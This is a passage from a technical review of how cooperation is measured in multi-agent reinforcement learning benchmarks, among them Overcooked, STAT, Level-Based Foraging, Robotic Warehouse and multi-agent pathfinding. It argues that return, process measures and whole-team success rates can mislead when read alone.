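The high correlation in the forced kitchen is less informative than it looks. Three onions and one dish must cross the counter for every soup, so a team needs four handovers per soup however well it plays. If each soup is worth 20 points, the number of handovers should be about a fifth of the reward.

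The results with people follow this rule closely. The best human team with MEP earned 120 points (six soups) and had 24 constructive interdependencies. The best team with HSP earned the same and had 25. The best teams with COLE and FCP each earned 100 points (five soups) and had 20. The averages over all the human teams also fit. A fifth of COLE's 56.87 points is 11.37, exactly the reported count, and a fifth of FCP's 35.34 is 7.07, against a reported 7.06.

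Biswas and colleagues conclude that reward is a reliable proxy for cooperation when cooperation is required. That is true in this kitchen, but mostly because both measures rise with the number of soups delivered. A pair that spends half the episode colliding and hesitating still makes four handovers for each soup it delivers. The correlation is therefore stronger evidence that the counting program works than that high-reward teams coordinate well.

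Some of the handover counts with artificial partners are lower than the rule allows. COLE earned 200 points in self-play, which would be ten soups and at least 40 handovers, but the paper reports 30.43. COLE, MEP and HSP also fall short with the human model. Either the program missed some handovers, or the rewards and counts come from different sets of runs. The paper also describes the task as delivering three soups, which would earn only 60 points, so teams must have been able to keep cooking after the third.

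The weak correlation in the open kitchen is more interesting, because the two measures aren't arithmetically linked there. A narrow range of counts may partly explain it. When agents teamed with people, even each agent's best team had fewer than four constructive interdependencies, and with so little variation, chance differences between episodes can more easily hide a relationship.

### Cooking separately as a plan

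A low count in the open kitchen is not necessarily a fault, because two capable cooks may do best by working separately. The extended version of *Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) distinguishes four kinds of interdependence in teams. The measure covers sequential interdependence, where one member's work depends on another's, and reciprocal interdependence, where members take turns. It leaves out pooled interdependence, where members work independently towards a common result. Two chefs who each take a pot and agree to stay out of each other's way therefore score zero, even though they have divided the work sensibly.

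Biswas and colleagues say that the coordinated strategy of passing onions is more efficient, though it fails if the partner doesn't join in. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly notes that in a kitchen with narrow passages, high reward often requires players to leave objects on counters for each other. The results for these agents do not show this advantage. In self-play, COLE made more constructive handovers than HSP but earned no more reward. When paired with the human model, HSP made fewer handovers than COLE and earned 60 points more.

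The results for human teams point weakly in the other direction. For every agent, the best team in the open kitchen made more constructive handovers than the average team. Some increase is expected because the best team also made more soup, but for three of the four agents it also made more handovers per soup (with COLE, 0.63 compared with 0.50 for the average team). These are four selected teams, so the pattern is suggestive at most.

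The choice also depends on the partner. Suppose two cooks working separately make six soups. If one of them starts passing onions, they make eight soups when the other cooperates and three when the other ignores the onions. Passing then produces more soups on average only if the partner cooperates with probability above 0.6, because 8 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.4 = 6. In the study, the agents took up between 2% and 30% of the handovers that people began in the open kitchen, so a person who noticed this would be right to stop attempting them.

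Biswas and colleagues reply, with good reason, that the designers claim these agents can adapt to varied partners, and some partners will want to cooperate. So an agent that works well alone but leaves its partner's onions on the counter has failed at the job it was trained for, even if the person compensates and the team earns a high reward. They add that unreturned cooperation can damage people's trust in the agent.

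By this argument, how an agent responds to its partner matters more than the total number of handovers. The scripted partner is the clearest test, because its plan never changes and the best response is to use the onions it supplies. With this partner, the failure also shows in the reward, which fell from 120 in self-play to 36 for COLE and to zero for HSP. Evaluators could have learned much of this from the reward alone, as long as they changed the partner.

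The response rates with people are harder to interpret. The paper calls an action a trigger if it could make a partner's action possible, such as putting an onion on the counter. But a person might put an onion down just to free their hands for a dish. If the agent then leaves the onion alone, that counts as a failure to respond, even though the person wasn't offering it. The forced kitchen provides a rough baseline, because the agents left 37% to 41% of handovers unanswered there even though they had no other way to get ingredients. Compared with that baseline, the share left unanswered in the open kitchen is 32 percentage points higher for COLE and 62 points higher for FCP. The kitchens differ in other ways, so this is only an estimate, but the agents seem to respond less when they could manage alone.

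### Rewarding handovers during training

One possible reason is that nothing in training encouraged the agents to respond. Biswas and colleagues suggest that when a task has several workable strategies, agents rarely explore the cooperative ones and settle into working alone. They therefore retrained FCP, MEP and HSP for five million steps with a modified reward:

modified reward = task reward + 0.3 × number of constructive interdependencies

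Constructive interdependence rose steadily during training with this reward and hardly changed with the original one. Task reward stayed about the same.

If a soup earns 20 points in training, a team would need 67 handover bonuses of 0.3 points each to make up for one lost soup. Unlike potential-based shaping, this bonus can change which joint policy is best, but only among policies that produce almost the same amount of soup, because ten handovers add only three points. It is therefore unsurprising that task reward did not fall. A larger bonus might well lead agents to pass onions that they could have carried faster themselves.

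The rule against loops matters more once agents are rewarded for their score, because two agents could otherwise collect a bonus for every handover by passing one onion back and forth. The published curves also show only training results. Biswas and colleagues hope that agents trained this way will cooperate better with a wider range of partners, but describe the experiment as preliminary.

### Unfamiliar kitchens and conflicting conventions

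HSP scored zero with the scripted partner, possibly because it had not learned how to act in a kitchen where onions kept appearing on the counter. A tendency to work alone seems less likely to explain the score, because an agent working alone could still have delivered soup in the open kitchen.

Gessler and colleagues saw this happen when they played with agents that Carroll and colleagues had trained. If a person left plates on several counters, the agents stopped making progress even in the simplest kitchen. Some stood in a corner, and others repeatedly put down an onion and picked it up again.

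A small game shows that agents can fail with new partners even when they have no convention to agree on. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons, which lights one of 2N bulbs. Whichever button she presses, the bulb's number is odd for one animal and even for the other, so her partner Bob can always work out the answer. Pairs trained in self-play still failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned to read only the bulbs that his own Alice lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

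The researchers then trained ten agents on each of the five standard Overcooked layouts. In a second version, training episodes began from positions that had arisen when different agents played together. The agents still trained only with copies of themselves, but they practised in situations that an unfamiliar partner might create. The table gives average returns over 500 episodes.

| Layout | Standard training: self-play | Standard training: cross-play | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play |
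|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In Forced Coordination, varied starts reduced the gap between self-play and cross-play from 61 points to about 8. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures with new partners in Overcooked come from unfamiliar situations, and that the game is unsuitable for testing whether strangers can coordinate. Their evidence is strong for Forced Coordination. Every soup there requires cooperation, but nearly any two agents could make one together after enough practice, so a task can require cooperation and still leave the agents with little to agree on.

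The conclusion is less secure for Coordination Ring, where a gap of 71 points remained. Players there share a narrow circular corridor and have to move in compatible directions, like the robots that must both keep left or both keep right. The researchers suggest that this layout has two equally good strategies, so some of the remaining gap may come from a real conflict between conventions. A considerable gap of 44 points also remained in Counter Circuit, and they attribute it to the larger number of situations that can arise there.

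In the results of Biswas and colleagues, an agent may have ignored an onion for at least two reasons. It may have found it better to fetch its own, or it may not have known what to do. The interdependence count is low in both cases, but the reward helps to tell them apart because an agent that works competently alone still delivers soup.

### Recipes that only one player can see

Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 so that players would need to communicate. Each player sees only the area near them, the required recipe varies, and in the new test kitchens only one player can see it. In some of these kitchens, a player can press a button that shows the recipe to both, but the team loses points for pressing it. This extends the choice in Cat and Dog between a reliable signal that reduces the reward and an arbitrary one that doesn't. Other kitchens have no such button, and players must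 work out the recipe from whether a delivery succeeded or from the ingredients their partner puts in the pot.

In the simpler kitchen with a button, agents trained by self-play averaged 154 points with their own partners and −55 with new ones, well below the zero that two idle players would have scored. Varied starts raised the score with new partners only to −17, so unfamiliar situations can't explain most of the failure. Self-play agents had developed private signals, such as placing a particular ingredient on the middle counter. With a new partner, some pairs stalled and others kept delivering the wrong dish.

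Other-Play scored 4 points in cross-play in the same kitchen, and FCP scored 46. FCP's gap between self-play and cross-play was smaller partly because it scored only 64 in self-play. In one of the kitchens where players must infer the recipe from each other's cooking, FCP had the smallest gap of the four methods but averaged only 1 point in cross-play, compared with 112 for agents trained with varied starts. Ranking methods by the gap alone would put FCP first in that kitchen, even though its agents make almost no soup with any partner.

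### Language models in the kitchen

*Collab-Overcooked* (2025) tests pairs of language model agents on longer recipes at six levels of difficulty. The two agents have access to different equipment, so each depends on the other, and they can ask each other for help. The benchmark reports the success rate and a score for progress through the recipe.

Success rate and progress score can rank models differently. At the fourth level, GPT-4o succeeded in more episodes than DeepSeek-V3 (34% versus 22%) but had a lower progress score (44 versus 50). At the first level, GPT-4o's progress score of 86 was below its success rate of 94%. If every successful episode earned full marks for progress, the score would be at least 94, so some episodes in which the team delivered the dish must have earned less.

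*Theory of Scene* (2026) also tested a version of this kitchen that gave both agents the full recipe and access to every station, and removed the requests. All the methods it compared delivered the dish in almost every episode. Because success no longer distinguished the methods, the paper reports how many dishes each team delivered within 50 steps. This count separates fast teams from slow ones, but it doesn't show whether the faster team cooperated or had one better cook.

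*Beyond Task Success*, an ICML 2026 paper, also extended Collab-Overcooked with kitchens in which either agent can complete the task alone. It used the record of each episode to check for helpful signals, redundant actions, and requests that the partner answered late or never. Across three families of language models, high task success often came with substantial waste.

These measures avoid part of the objection to counting handovers. Two agents who sensibly work apart make few handovers, but they need not make redundant moves or unanswered requests, which waste a turn or a message whatever the best plan is. Whether the waste matters still depends on the goal. It may have no effect if the team only has to deliver one dish before a generous deadline, and a large effect if the team has to deliver as many as possible.

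Some of the apparent success may also come from the verifier that guides the agents' actions in this benchmark. *Beyond Task Success* counts the verifier's corrections as coordination overhead. A team that needed many corrections can have the same success rate as one that needed none. Results also depended strongly on which model played which role. Prompting the models to reason about their partner's thinking improved some measures but did not reliably remove the failures.

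## Task allocation, foraging and warehouses with equal returns

Agents that divide tasks among themselves seldom need the handovers that cooking requires, but they waste time if two of them head for the same task. Cardei and colleagues built STAT (the Spatial Task Allocation Testbed) around that mistake, to test whether teams with the same return make it equally often.

### Picking tasks in STAT

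Between three and nine agents start at the same point on a grid, with 6 to 100 tasks scattered over it. Every agent sees everything. A free agent chooses one of the available tasks, travels to it, and works there for a fixed number of steps before it can choose again. Agents don't have to find paths or avoid collisions, so they have little to learn besides which task to choose. If several agents choose the same task at the same step, the nearest one gets it and the others idle for that step.

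The paper sorts process measures into four groups, and STAT has one main measure in each:

- Interference: assignment conflicts, the number of tasks that more than one agent chose at a step.
- Coordination efficiency: forced idle, the number of agents that lost a conflict and had to wait.
- Participation: assignment diversity, the number of different tasks that agents newly took on after the conflicts were settled, divided here by the number of agents.
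- Task completion: throughput, the number of tasks completed per step.

Suppose that at one step, four agents in a team of five choose between tasks while the fifth finishes a job. If three of the four choose task P from distances of 2, 3 and 5 squares, the agent 2 squares away gets it and the other two wait.

| | Three choose P, one chooses Q | Two choose P, two choose Q | All four choose different tasks |
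|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment conflicts | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Forced idle | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Assignment diversity per agent | 2/5 = 0.4 | 2/5 = 0.4 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| Tasks completed at this step | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two teams lose the same amount of work, but the second has twice as many conflicts because the measure counts contested tasks, not the agents contesting them. Throughput does not change until later steps.

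Over a whole episode, assignment diversity nearly equals throughput, so reporting both adds little information. Each task has one final owner and one completion, so a team that finishes every task makes exactly as many new assignments as completions. In the published results for five agents and 12 tasks, for example, one method has a throughput of 0.541, or 0.108 per agent, and a reported diversity of 0.109 per agent.

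### Why lost steps barely change the return

Each agent loses one point per step, except at a step when it completes a task. Then it earns a base payment, multiplied by 1 plus a tenth of the number of tasks the team has completed so far. The base starts at 30 and falls by half a point every ten steps. Six tasks completed within the first ten steps would therefore pay

30 × (1.1 + 1.2 + 1.3 + 1.4 + 1.5 + 1.6) = 243

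Any team that finishes all six tasks reasonably quickly gets nearly all of this. Losing a conflict has no penalty of its own, and the team loses points only if the delay holds it up. So the returns in a given setting are close together. In the smallest setting, with three agents and six tasks, the worst of nine learning methods averaged 211.7 points and the best 215.2.

### The test on 276 pairs

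Cardei and colleagues trained the nine methods in nine settings. One method could not handle the larger settings and ran in only three, which leaves 276 pairs of methods trained in the same setting. For each pair with similar mean returns, the researchers divided the larger process count by the smaller.

| Returns differ by at most | Pairs | At least twofold gap in conflicts | At least twofold gap in forced idle |
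|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 121 | 31 | 38 |
| 2% | 199 | 58 | 80 |
| 3% | 244 | 76 | 103 |

At the 1% threshold, 38 pairs have a twofold gap in forced idle, and 31 of these also have one in conflicts. No pair has a twofold gap in conflicts alone. Nine pairs have a gap of fivefold or more.

The comparisons are less independent than the total suggests. MAPPO and IPPO are both versions of proximal policy optimisation. MAPPO's agents learn with an evaluator that sees the whole state, while IPPO's agents learn separately. In seven of the nine settings their published results are identical to the last digit, perhaps because every STAT agent already sees the whole state. In those settings the two methods can't differ on any measure, and comparing either one with a third method gives the same result.

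The result does not depend on the duplicates. Recomputing from the published final scores gives the same 121 pairs, of which 32 (26%) have a twofold gap in forced idle per decision opportunity. The paper reports 38, presumably because it uses a different way of averaging. Without the duplicates, 28 of 98 pairs (29%) have such a gap.

The gaps vary more in what they mean for the team. The table shows two pairs with similar outcomes. MAA2C is another method whose evaluator sees the whole state. In independent Q-learning (IQL), each agent estimates the value of its own actions and treats its teammates as part of the environment.

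| Setting | Method | Mean return | Forced idle per decision opportunity | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, 6 tasks, small grid | IPPO | 214.9 | 0.040 | 0.503 |
| | MAA2C | 213.8 | 0.226 | 0.475 |
| 5 agents, 50 tasks, large grid | MAA2C | 2,671.8 | 0.033 | 0.189 |
| | IQL | 2,674.9 | 0.218 | 0.189 |

In the small setting, the more wasteful team completed tasks about 6% more slowly, but its return was only 0.5% lower. In the large setting, IQL's agents idled more than six times as often as MAA2C's, with no measurable loss in return or speed. Agents there spend most of their time crossing the grid, so an occasional lost step makes little difference.

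The objection that waste doesn't matter when it does no harm is right about some of the 38 pairs. A second objection, that ratios of small numbers exaggerate differences, is also partly right. With 100 tasks, IQL's forced idle is nine times MAA2C's (0.154 against 0.017), an absolute gap of 0.137. With five agents and 12 tasks, IQL has 0.533 and a method called QTRAN has 0.414. That gap of 0.119 is almost as large, but the ratio is only 1.3, so the pair counts as having no notable difference. Ratios also give more weight to settings where agents rarely clash. An evaluator would do better to publish the absolute numbers and, where possible, the time lost as a result.

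The evidence for equal returns is also weak in the 100-task setting. The 95% confidence intervals there extend 2% to 4% on either side of the mean, so the true returns may differ even when two means are within 1% of each other.

### Charging agents for clashes

Perhaps the agents clashed simply because the reward never told them not to. To check, Cardei and colleagues retrained three methods with five agents and 12 tasks, using

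training reward = task reward − λ × number of agents that lost a conflict

with λ at 0 or 1. They then scored all the teams on the task reward alone. FDQN is a centralised method, in which one network chooses for the whole team.

| Method | Change in conflict rate with the penalty | Conflict rate with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| FDQN | −22.4% | 0.0756 |
| QMIX | −11.7% | 0.1241 |
| IQL | −3.8% | 0.2334 |

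Task return changed by less than 0.4% for every method, or under two points out of about 500. An evaluator who looked only at the return would have concluded that the penalty had no effect.

The experiment also shows that the missing penalty explains only part of the difference between methods, at least when the penalty is one point. That is small beside a task reward of 30 or more, and the researchers tried no other value. Unsurprisingly, IQL improved least, since an agent that learns alone has little way of telling which task its teammates are about to choose.

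The choice of denominator affects how FDQN and IQL compare. In the paper's main results for the same setting, both have 0.260 conflicts per decision opportunity. In the penalty experiment, IQL's conflict rate is three times FDQN's, but that rate is probably per time step. An agent that loses a conflict has to choose again at the next step, so a team that keeps clashing also creates more decision opportunities, which lowers its rate per opportunity. Dividing by opportunities is meant to make comparisons fair, but it can understate conflict in the teams that clash most.

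### More space, more tasks, more agents

Changing one feature of STAT at a time produced three different patterns.

A larger grid mainly makes the agents travel further. With five agents and 25 tasks, doubling the grid's length and width cut FDQN's return from 1,264 to 858 and its throughput from 0.318 to 0.174, while its conflicts per opportunity fell from 0.143 to 0.089. Longer journeys probably spread out the times when agents become free, so fewer of them choose at once. Because the grid changed, we can't conclude from the lower return that the team became worse at coordinating, or from the lower conflict rate that it became better.

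Return rose with the number of tasks, largely because there were more rewards to earn. Total conflicts generally rose too, but on the large grid, conflicts per opportunity fell for every method as the number of tasks increased from 25 to 100. A report could therefore show conflicts rising or falling, depending on whether it used the total or the rate per opportunity.

When the team grew from three to five agents with 12 tasks, MAPPO's throughput rose from 0.408 to 0.557 tasks per step, so it finished in about 22 steps instead of 29. Its return still fell, from 512.9 to 507.4, because every agent loses a point per step. Five agents lost about 108 points over 22 steps, while three lost about 88 over 29. Forced idle also rose for every method that ran in both settings. Whether the larger team is better depends on whether the designer wants the tasks done soon or with few agent-hours, and this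 return favors few agent-hours.

### Failed lifts in Level-Based Foraging

STAT was designed to make clashes visible, which leaves open whether anything similar happens in benchmarks that other people built. In Level-Based Foraging, agents walk around a grid collecting food. Each agent and each piece of food has a level, and agents standing next to the food can collect it only if they choose the "load" action together and their levels add up to at least the food's level.

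*Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the usual reward. The reward for a piece of food is its level divided by the total level of all the food, and the agents that lifted it split this in proportion to their own levels. If agents of levels 1 and 2 lift food of level 3, and the food levels add up to 5, they receive 0.2 and 0.4. The team receives a total of 1 if it collects all the food. Failed attempts carry no penalty.

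Cardei and colleagues added up the agents' rewards and ran two-agent tasks in which both agents had to lift every item, so every success required cooperation.

| Method (two agents, full view) | Return | Share of load events that failed | Throughput | Delay once enough agents were in place (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 0.984 | 0.532 | 0.167 | 1.20 |
| IQL | 0.994 | 0.188 | 0.194 | 1.03 |

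IQL's failure rate was 65% lower than MAPPO's, and it collected food 16% faster. MAPPO's agents made roughly 2.2 failed attempts per episode, and IQL's made about 0.5. When the agents could see only nearby squares, MAPPO, IPPO and IQL again had nearly equal returns (0.981 to 0.990), but IQL failed about half as often as the other two and worked about 20% faster.

Some of those failures may have been harmless. The paper separately counts synchronisation failures, in which enough agents stood beside the food but too few of them chose to load. These made up only 3.4% of MAPPO's load events. In nearly all its other failures, an agent tried to lift the food before enough help had arrived. Since failed attempts carry no penalty, an agent can keep trying while it waits, so that the food is lifted as soon as its partner joins in. But MAPPO's teams also took slightly longer to lift the food once both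 agents were there, so trying early did not improve their timing.

With three agents, smaller groups can lift some of the food, so it is useful to know who took part. Participation balance is 1 when every agent joins in equally many successful lifts, and 0.63 when two agents share all of them and the third joins in none. Partner diversity is the share of possible teammates with whom an agent has lifted something. When the agents saw only part of the grid, MAPPO had a higher return than IPPO (0.872 against 0.785), as well as higher participation balance and partner diversity.

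QMIX had the lowest failure rate of any three-agent team with a full view, at 0.206, but it also collected almost no food, with a return of 0.033. A team can have a low failure rate because it rarely attempts the task.

### An uncongested warehouse with no deliveries

The same problem is clearer in the Robotic Warehouse benchmark, where robots fetch requested shelves through narrow aisles and bring them to a delivery point. Cardei and colleagues recorded how often a robot tried and failed to move forward. The results below are for four robots in the "small" warehouse, in 500-step episodes.

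| | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Share of forward moves blocked | 0.0016 | 0.0227 |
| Deliveries per episode | 0.120 | 2.708 |
| Steps per delivery, as logged | 42.3 | 131.9 |
| Unevenness of deliveries between robots | 0.150 | 0.280 |

MAPPO's robots rarely blocked each other, but they also made very few deliveries. IPPO's robots were blocked 14 times as often and made over 20 times as many deliveries. MAPPO's team would look better coordinated if congestion were the only measure.

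Two further measures favour MAPPO even more misleadingly, because the logging software records zero steps per delivery and zero unevenness when a team makes no deliveries in an episode, and low values normally count as good. Anyone who ranked the algorithms by these recorded values would put MAPPO first, although the researchers warn readers about the convention. Dividing 500 steps by the mean number of deliveries instead gives about 4,200 steps per delivery for MAPPO and 185 for IPPO.

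MAPPO's results also varied widely between training runs. Its robots stood still for 19% of their actions on average, with a confidence interval of ±53 percentage points. Five runs would produce those figures if one team stood still about 95% of the time and the other four almost never did. The average therefore describes none of the teams well, and most of them were probably active but wandering or turning on the spot.

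Return is the trustworthy measure in this benchmark because each delivery earned one point in the reported results, so the return equals the number of deliveries. Process measures could not have revealed that a team delivers so little, though they could help explain why.

### When hidden waste would start to matter

If the task, the teammates and the prices never change, an evaluator can ignore waste that reduces neither return nor anything else of value. The argument for measuring it anyway must rest on a testable prediction that one of these will change and the wasteful team will then do worse.

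Prices are the easiest to change. *Learning Task Embeddings for Teamwork Adaptation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses versions of Level-Based Foraging in which an agent loses 0.1 for each failed attempt to pick up food. If the two-agent teams above kept behaving as they did, about 2.2 failures would bring MAPPO's return down from 0.984 to about 0.76, and about 0.5 failures would leave IQL's near 0.95. A gap of 0.01 would become one of nearly 0.2. Real robots pay for failed lifts in battery charge and wear, so a designer who has left these out of the reward has a good reason to count them. (The teams might also behave differently if they trained with the charge.)

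*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a benchmark for agents with partly conflicting interests, makes such changes a routine part of evaluation. Its documentation argues that two algorithms may have indistinguishable returns under one reward but behave quite differently under another. A published ranking would then reflect the benchmark's choice of reward. The documentation therefore recommends comparing algorithms under several rewards and auditing their behaviour.

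Tests on a changed task give less support to process measures. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) examined five single-agent policies that behaved identically when the agent had five jobs to complete. On harder versions of the task, with six to ten jobs, their success rates diverged. Because the policies had behaved identically on the original task, neither success rates nor process measures taken there could have distinguished them.

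A team's performance can also change unexpectedly with new partners, as the cross-play results in Hanabi and Overcooked showed. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) found that agents trained together can learn to ignore their observations entirely and rely on a shared convention. Such a team might have very few conflicts among its own members but many with a newcomer, so a low conflict rate could even be a sign of fragility. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that policies tuned for cooperation under ideal conditions often fail to withstand disturbances or recover from them.

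The STAT results do not yet settle the matter. The researchers trained a new team for each setting, so the scaling comparisons show how hard each setting is to learn, not how well an existing team handles a change. A direct test would take the 121 outcome-similar pairs and, without retraining, add tasks, swap in an unfamiliar agent or increase the penalty for a lost step. If the teams with fewer conflicts then kept more of their return, conflicts would be an early warning. If they did no better, the objection would stand except for harms that the reward omits. Cardei and colleagues describe most of their comparisons as observational and leave the causal question to later work.

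Good coordination in one foraging task may not predict how well a method learns another. With two agents and a partial view, IQL had the fewest failed loads and the best return of the three successful methods. In the three-agent task with a full view, its return was 0.303, while MAPPO and IPPO scored above 0.98.

### High reward under threat

Unlike failed lifts and lost steps, the threat of punishment by one member can make a group efficient. *Can Standard MARL Metrics Distinguish Communicative from Strategic Action?*, an ICML 2026 paper, studies a small foraging world in which one agent, the "Tyrant", can penalise the others and they cannot retaliate in kind. The group settled into high-reward behaviour that standard measures could barely distinguish from that of a group of equals.

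The paper borrows the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's distinction between strategic action, in which one party gets its way by influencing the others, and a consensus that people accept as justified. Both count as success when measured by reward. The paper's coercion index tracks how the other agents yield to credible threats, and it showed this difference when total return did not.

The rate of yielding has to be compared with a baseline, because agents also step aside for ordinary reasons, such as another agent being closer to the food. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents give up contested food in 70% of their encounters with the Tyrant, but in only 30% when its power to punish is switched off. The threat then accounts for 40 percentage points of the yielding. If the Tyrant eats whatever the others leave, the total food collected and the group's return are the same in both cases.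 Individual returns would show that the Tyrant eats more, but not whether it reached the food first or frightened the others away.

A high score on such an index does not always indicate a problem. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026), agents learn when to punish one another. One of the test tasks is also a foraging game, in which some agents are drawn to forbidden berries, which reduce what the group can collect. With the paper's method, punishment kept these agents away from the berries and the group reached the best possible return. Under most of the other methods, they kept taking the berries. The deterred agents are also yielding to a credible threat, but here that benefits the group.

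Agents can also punish so much that they neglect the task. In another game from the same paper, two agents trained with a rival method ended up punishing every action, which earned them artificial reward for punishing but very little real reward. Total return reveals that failure, but it can't distinguish the Tyrant's group from a group of equals. A coercion index can't tell a tyrant from a fair enforcer either, so the evaluator also has to know who has the power to punish and what they use it to prevent.

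## Tasks in which every agent must finish

The total reward of the Tyrant's group did not show how the agents shared it. Even without threats, an average over agents can mislead when the team succeeds only if every agent finishes. Each agent that finishes raises the average, even if the team fails because another does not.

### From one agent to the whole team

Suppose 64 robots each have their own destination, and the goal is for all of them to arrive before time runs out. Each robot arrives with probability 0.98, independently of the others. On average, 98% of the robots arrive, but the probability that all of them arrive is 0.98⁶⁴, or about 27%. For the team to succeed in 90% of episodes, each robot would have to arrive in 99.84% of them.

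Agents in a shared space get in each other's way, so their failures are seldom independent. Let a be the average share of agents that finish, N the number of agents and p the whole-team success rate. The share is 1 in a successful episode and at most (N − 1)/N in a failed one, because at least one agent is missing. Putting these values into the limits from the first section gives

1 − N·(1 − a) ≤ p ≤ a

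The table applies this to teams whose agents finish 98% of the time on average.

| Agents | Lowest possible p | p if agents fail independently | Highest possible p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 96% | 98% |
| 8 | 84% | 85% | 98% |
| 16 | 68% | 72% | 98% |
| 32 | 36% | 52% | 98% |
| 64 | 0% | 27% | 98% |
| 128 | 0% | 8% | 98% |

When agents tend to fail together (positive dependence), their failures fall in fewer episodes, so p rises. If the 64 robots always fail in pairs, by jamming in a doorway, p is 0.98³², or 52%. If they fail in groups of eight, p is 85%. If the only cause of failure is a power cut that stops all 64 in 2% of episodes, p equals the average of 98%.

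Negative dependence between agents' failures spreads them over more episodes. If 64 robots each need a charging point and there are only 63, one robot fails in every episode. The robots' average success rate is then 98.4%, but the team never succeeds.

### Pathfinding with 4 to 128 agents

In multi-agent pathfinding, each agent must move across a grid from a start cell to its own goal cell without colliding with the others. *POGEMA* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark for a version in which each agent sees only the cells around it. Its individual success rate records whether an agent reached its goal, while its cooperative success rate is 1 only if all the agents did. An agent earns one point for reaching its goal and nothing otherwise. The mean undiscounted return per agent therefore equals the individual success rate, and the reward has no term for all the agents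 finishing.

*POGEMA* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version with an optional shared reward, which is the number of goals reached at a step divided by the number of agents. If each goal counts once, the rewards over an episode add up to the share of agents that reached their goals. But the benchmark's main score for a team is zero if any agent fails to reach its goal. Agents can therefore be trained with partial credit for each arrival but evaluated on whether all of them arrive.

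The 2022 paper tested a simple planner in which each agent repeatedly computes its own shortest path, treating the others as fixed obstacles. An agent with no path moves towards its goal anyway, and one that keeps going back and forth sometimes waits. The second column below gives the planner's results on a 32 × 32 grid, where an instance presumably counts as solved when all the agents arrive. The other two columns give the calculated individual rates that would produce those results.

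| Agents | Instances solved | Individual rate if agents fail independently | Individual rate if they fail in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 32 | 96% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 64 | 80% | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| 128 | 22% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Under either assumption, the individual rate drops by at most about two points, while the share of solved instances drops by 76 points. A reader who saw only the individual rate would think the planner works well with 128 agents.

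Larger teams have more agents that might fail, but they also crowd the grid. With 32 agents, the same planner solved 96% of instances on this grid and 84% on a 16 × 16 grid.

Whole-team success rates can also show that agents do not fail independently. *Cooperative Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2024) reports success rates, apparently for whole teams, for an older learned planner called PRIMAL on an 80 × 80 map. They fall from 67% with four agents to 33% with 16 and 6% with 64. If failures were independent, the individual success rate would have to rise from 90% to 96% as the team grows. Agents are unlikely to become more reliable in a larger crowd. A better explanation is that failures cluster, perhaps because some instances are hard for many agents at once. Readers can check this only when a paper reports both individual and whole-team rates.

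*SIGMA* (2025) reports both the share of agents that reach their goals, which it calls the arrival rate, and the success rate for the whole task, for teams of 4 to 128 agents. Its method's lead over other learned planners in success rate grows with team size. Such a lead can widen even if the agents' individual advantage stays the same. For example, suppose agents fail independently, and those using one method arrive 99% of the time while those using another arrive 98% of the time. The gap in team success rate is then 4 points for teams of four (96% against 92%) and 25 points for teams of 64 (53% against 27%).

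The two rates can also rank teams differently. In *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Pitanov, Skrynnik and colleagues (2023) prefer the policy with higher individual and cooperative rates, but this criterion can't rank two policies when each leads on one rate. For example, a team of 64 in which exactly one agent fails to finish every episode has an individual rate of 98.4% and a cooperative rate of zero, while a team in which every agent finishes in 90% of episodes and none finish in the rest scores 90% on both.

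Papers use "success rate" for both measures. In *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026), it means the share of instances in which all the agents reach their goals. In *Where Paths Collide* (2025), a survey of the field, and in the two navigation tasks of *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025), it means the share of agents that reach their goals. The imaginary robots above would therefore have a success rate of 27% under the first definition and 98% under the second.

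Measures of time involve the same choice. The sum of costs adds up the agents' arrival times, while the makespan is the arrival time of the last agent. If 63 robots arrive at step 20 and the last at step 120, the average arrival time is under 22 steps, but a task that needs all 64 isn't finished until step 120.

### One key for two doors

Negative dependence is strongest when all the agents need something that only one of them can hold. Malenfant and Richards built such a task in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They named it the Manitokan task after a practice among Indigenous peoples of the North American plains of leaving goods for others to find.

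Two agents move around a 4 × 4 grid. Each has a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns 0.5 as soon as it opens its door. If both doors open, each agent earns another 1 and the episode ends. Otherwise it ends after 150 steps. For both to succeed, the first agent has to find the key, open its own door and drop the key so that the second can pick it up and open the other door.

Agents see only the nearest cells, so an agent that comes across the key cannot tell whether its partner left it there or nobody has touched it yet. Malenfant and Richards therefore call dropping the key a hidden gift. The giver loses nothing, because it has no further use for the key once its own door is open.

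| Outcome | Share of doors opened | Mean reward per agent | Joint goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No door opens | 0% | 0 | Missed |
| One door opens | 50% | 0.25 | Missed |
| Both doors open | 100% | 1.5 | Reached |

Suppose that in one pair of agents, whoever finds the key first always opens a door and then keeps the key. This pair opens half of the doors and averages a reward of 0.25 per agent, but it never succeeds. Another pair opens both doors in 10% of episodes and neither in the rest, so it averages only 0.15. The pair that never succeeds therefore has the higher average reward, even though the joint reward is large.

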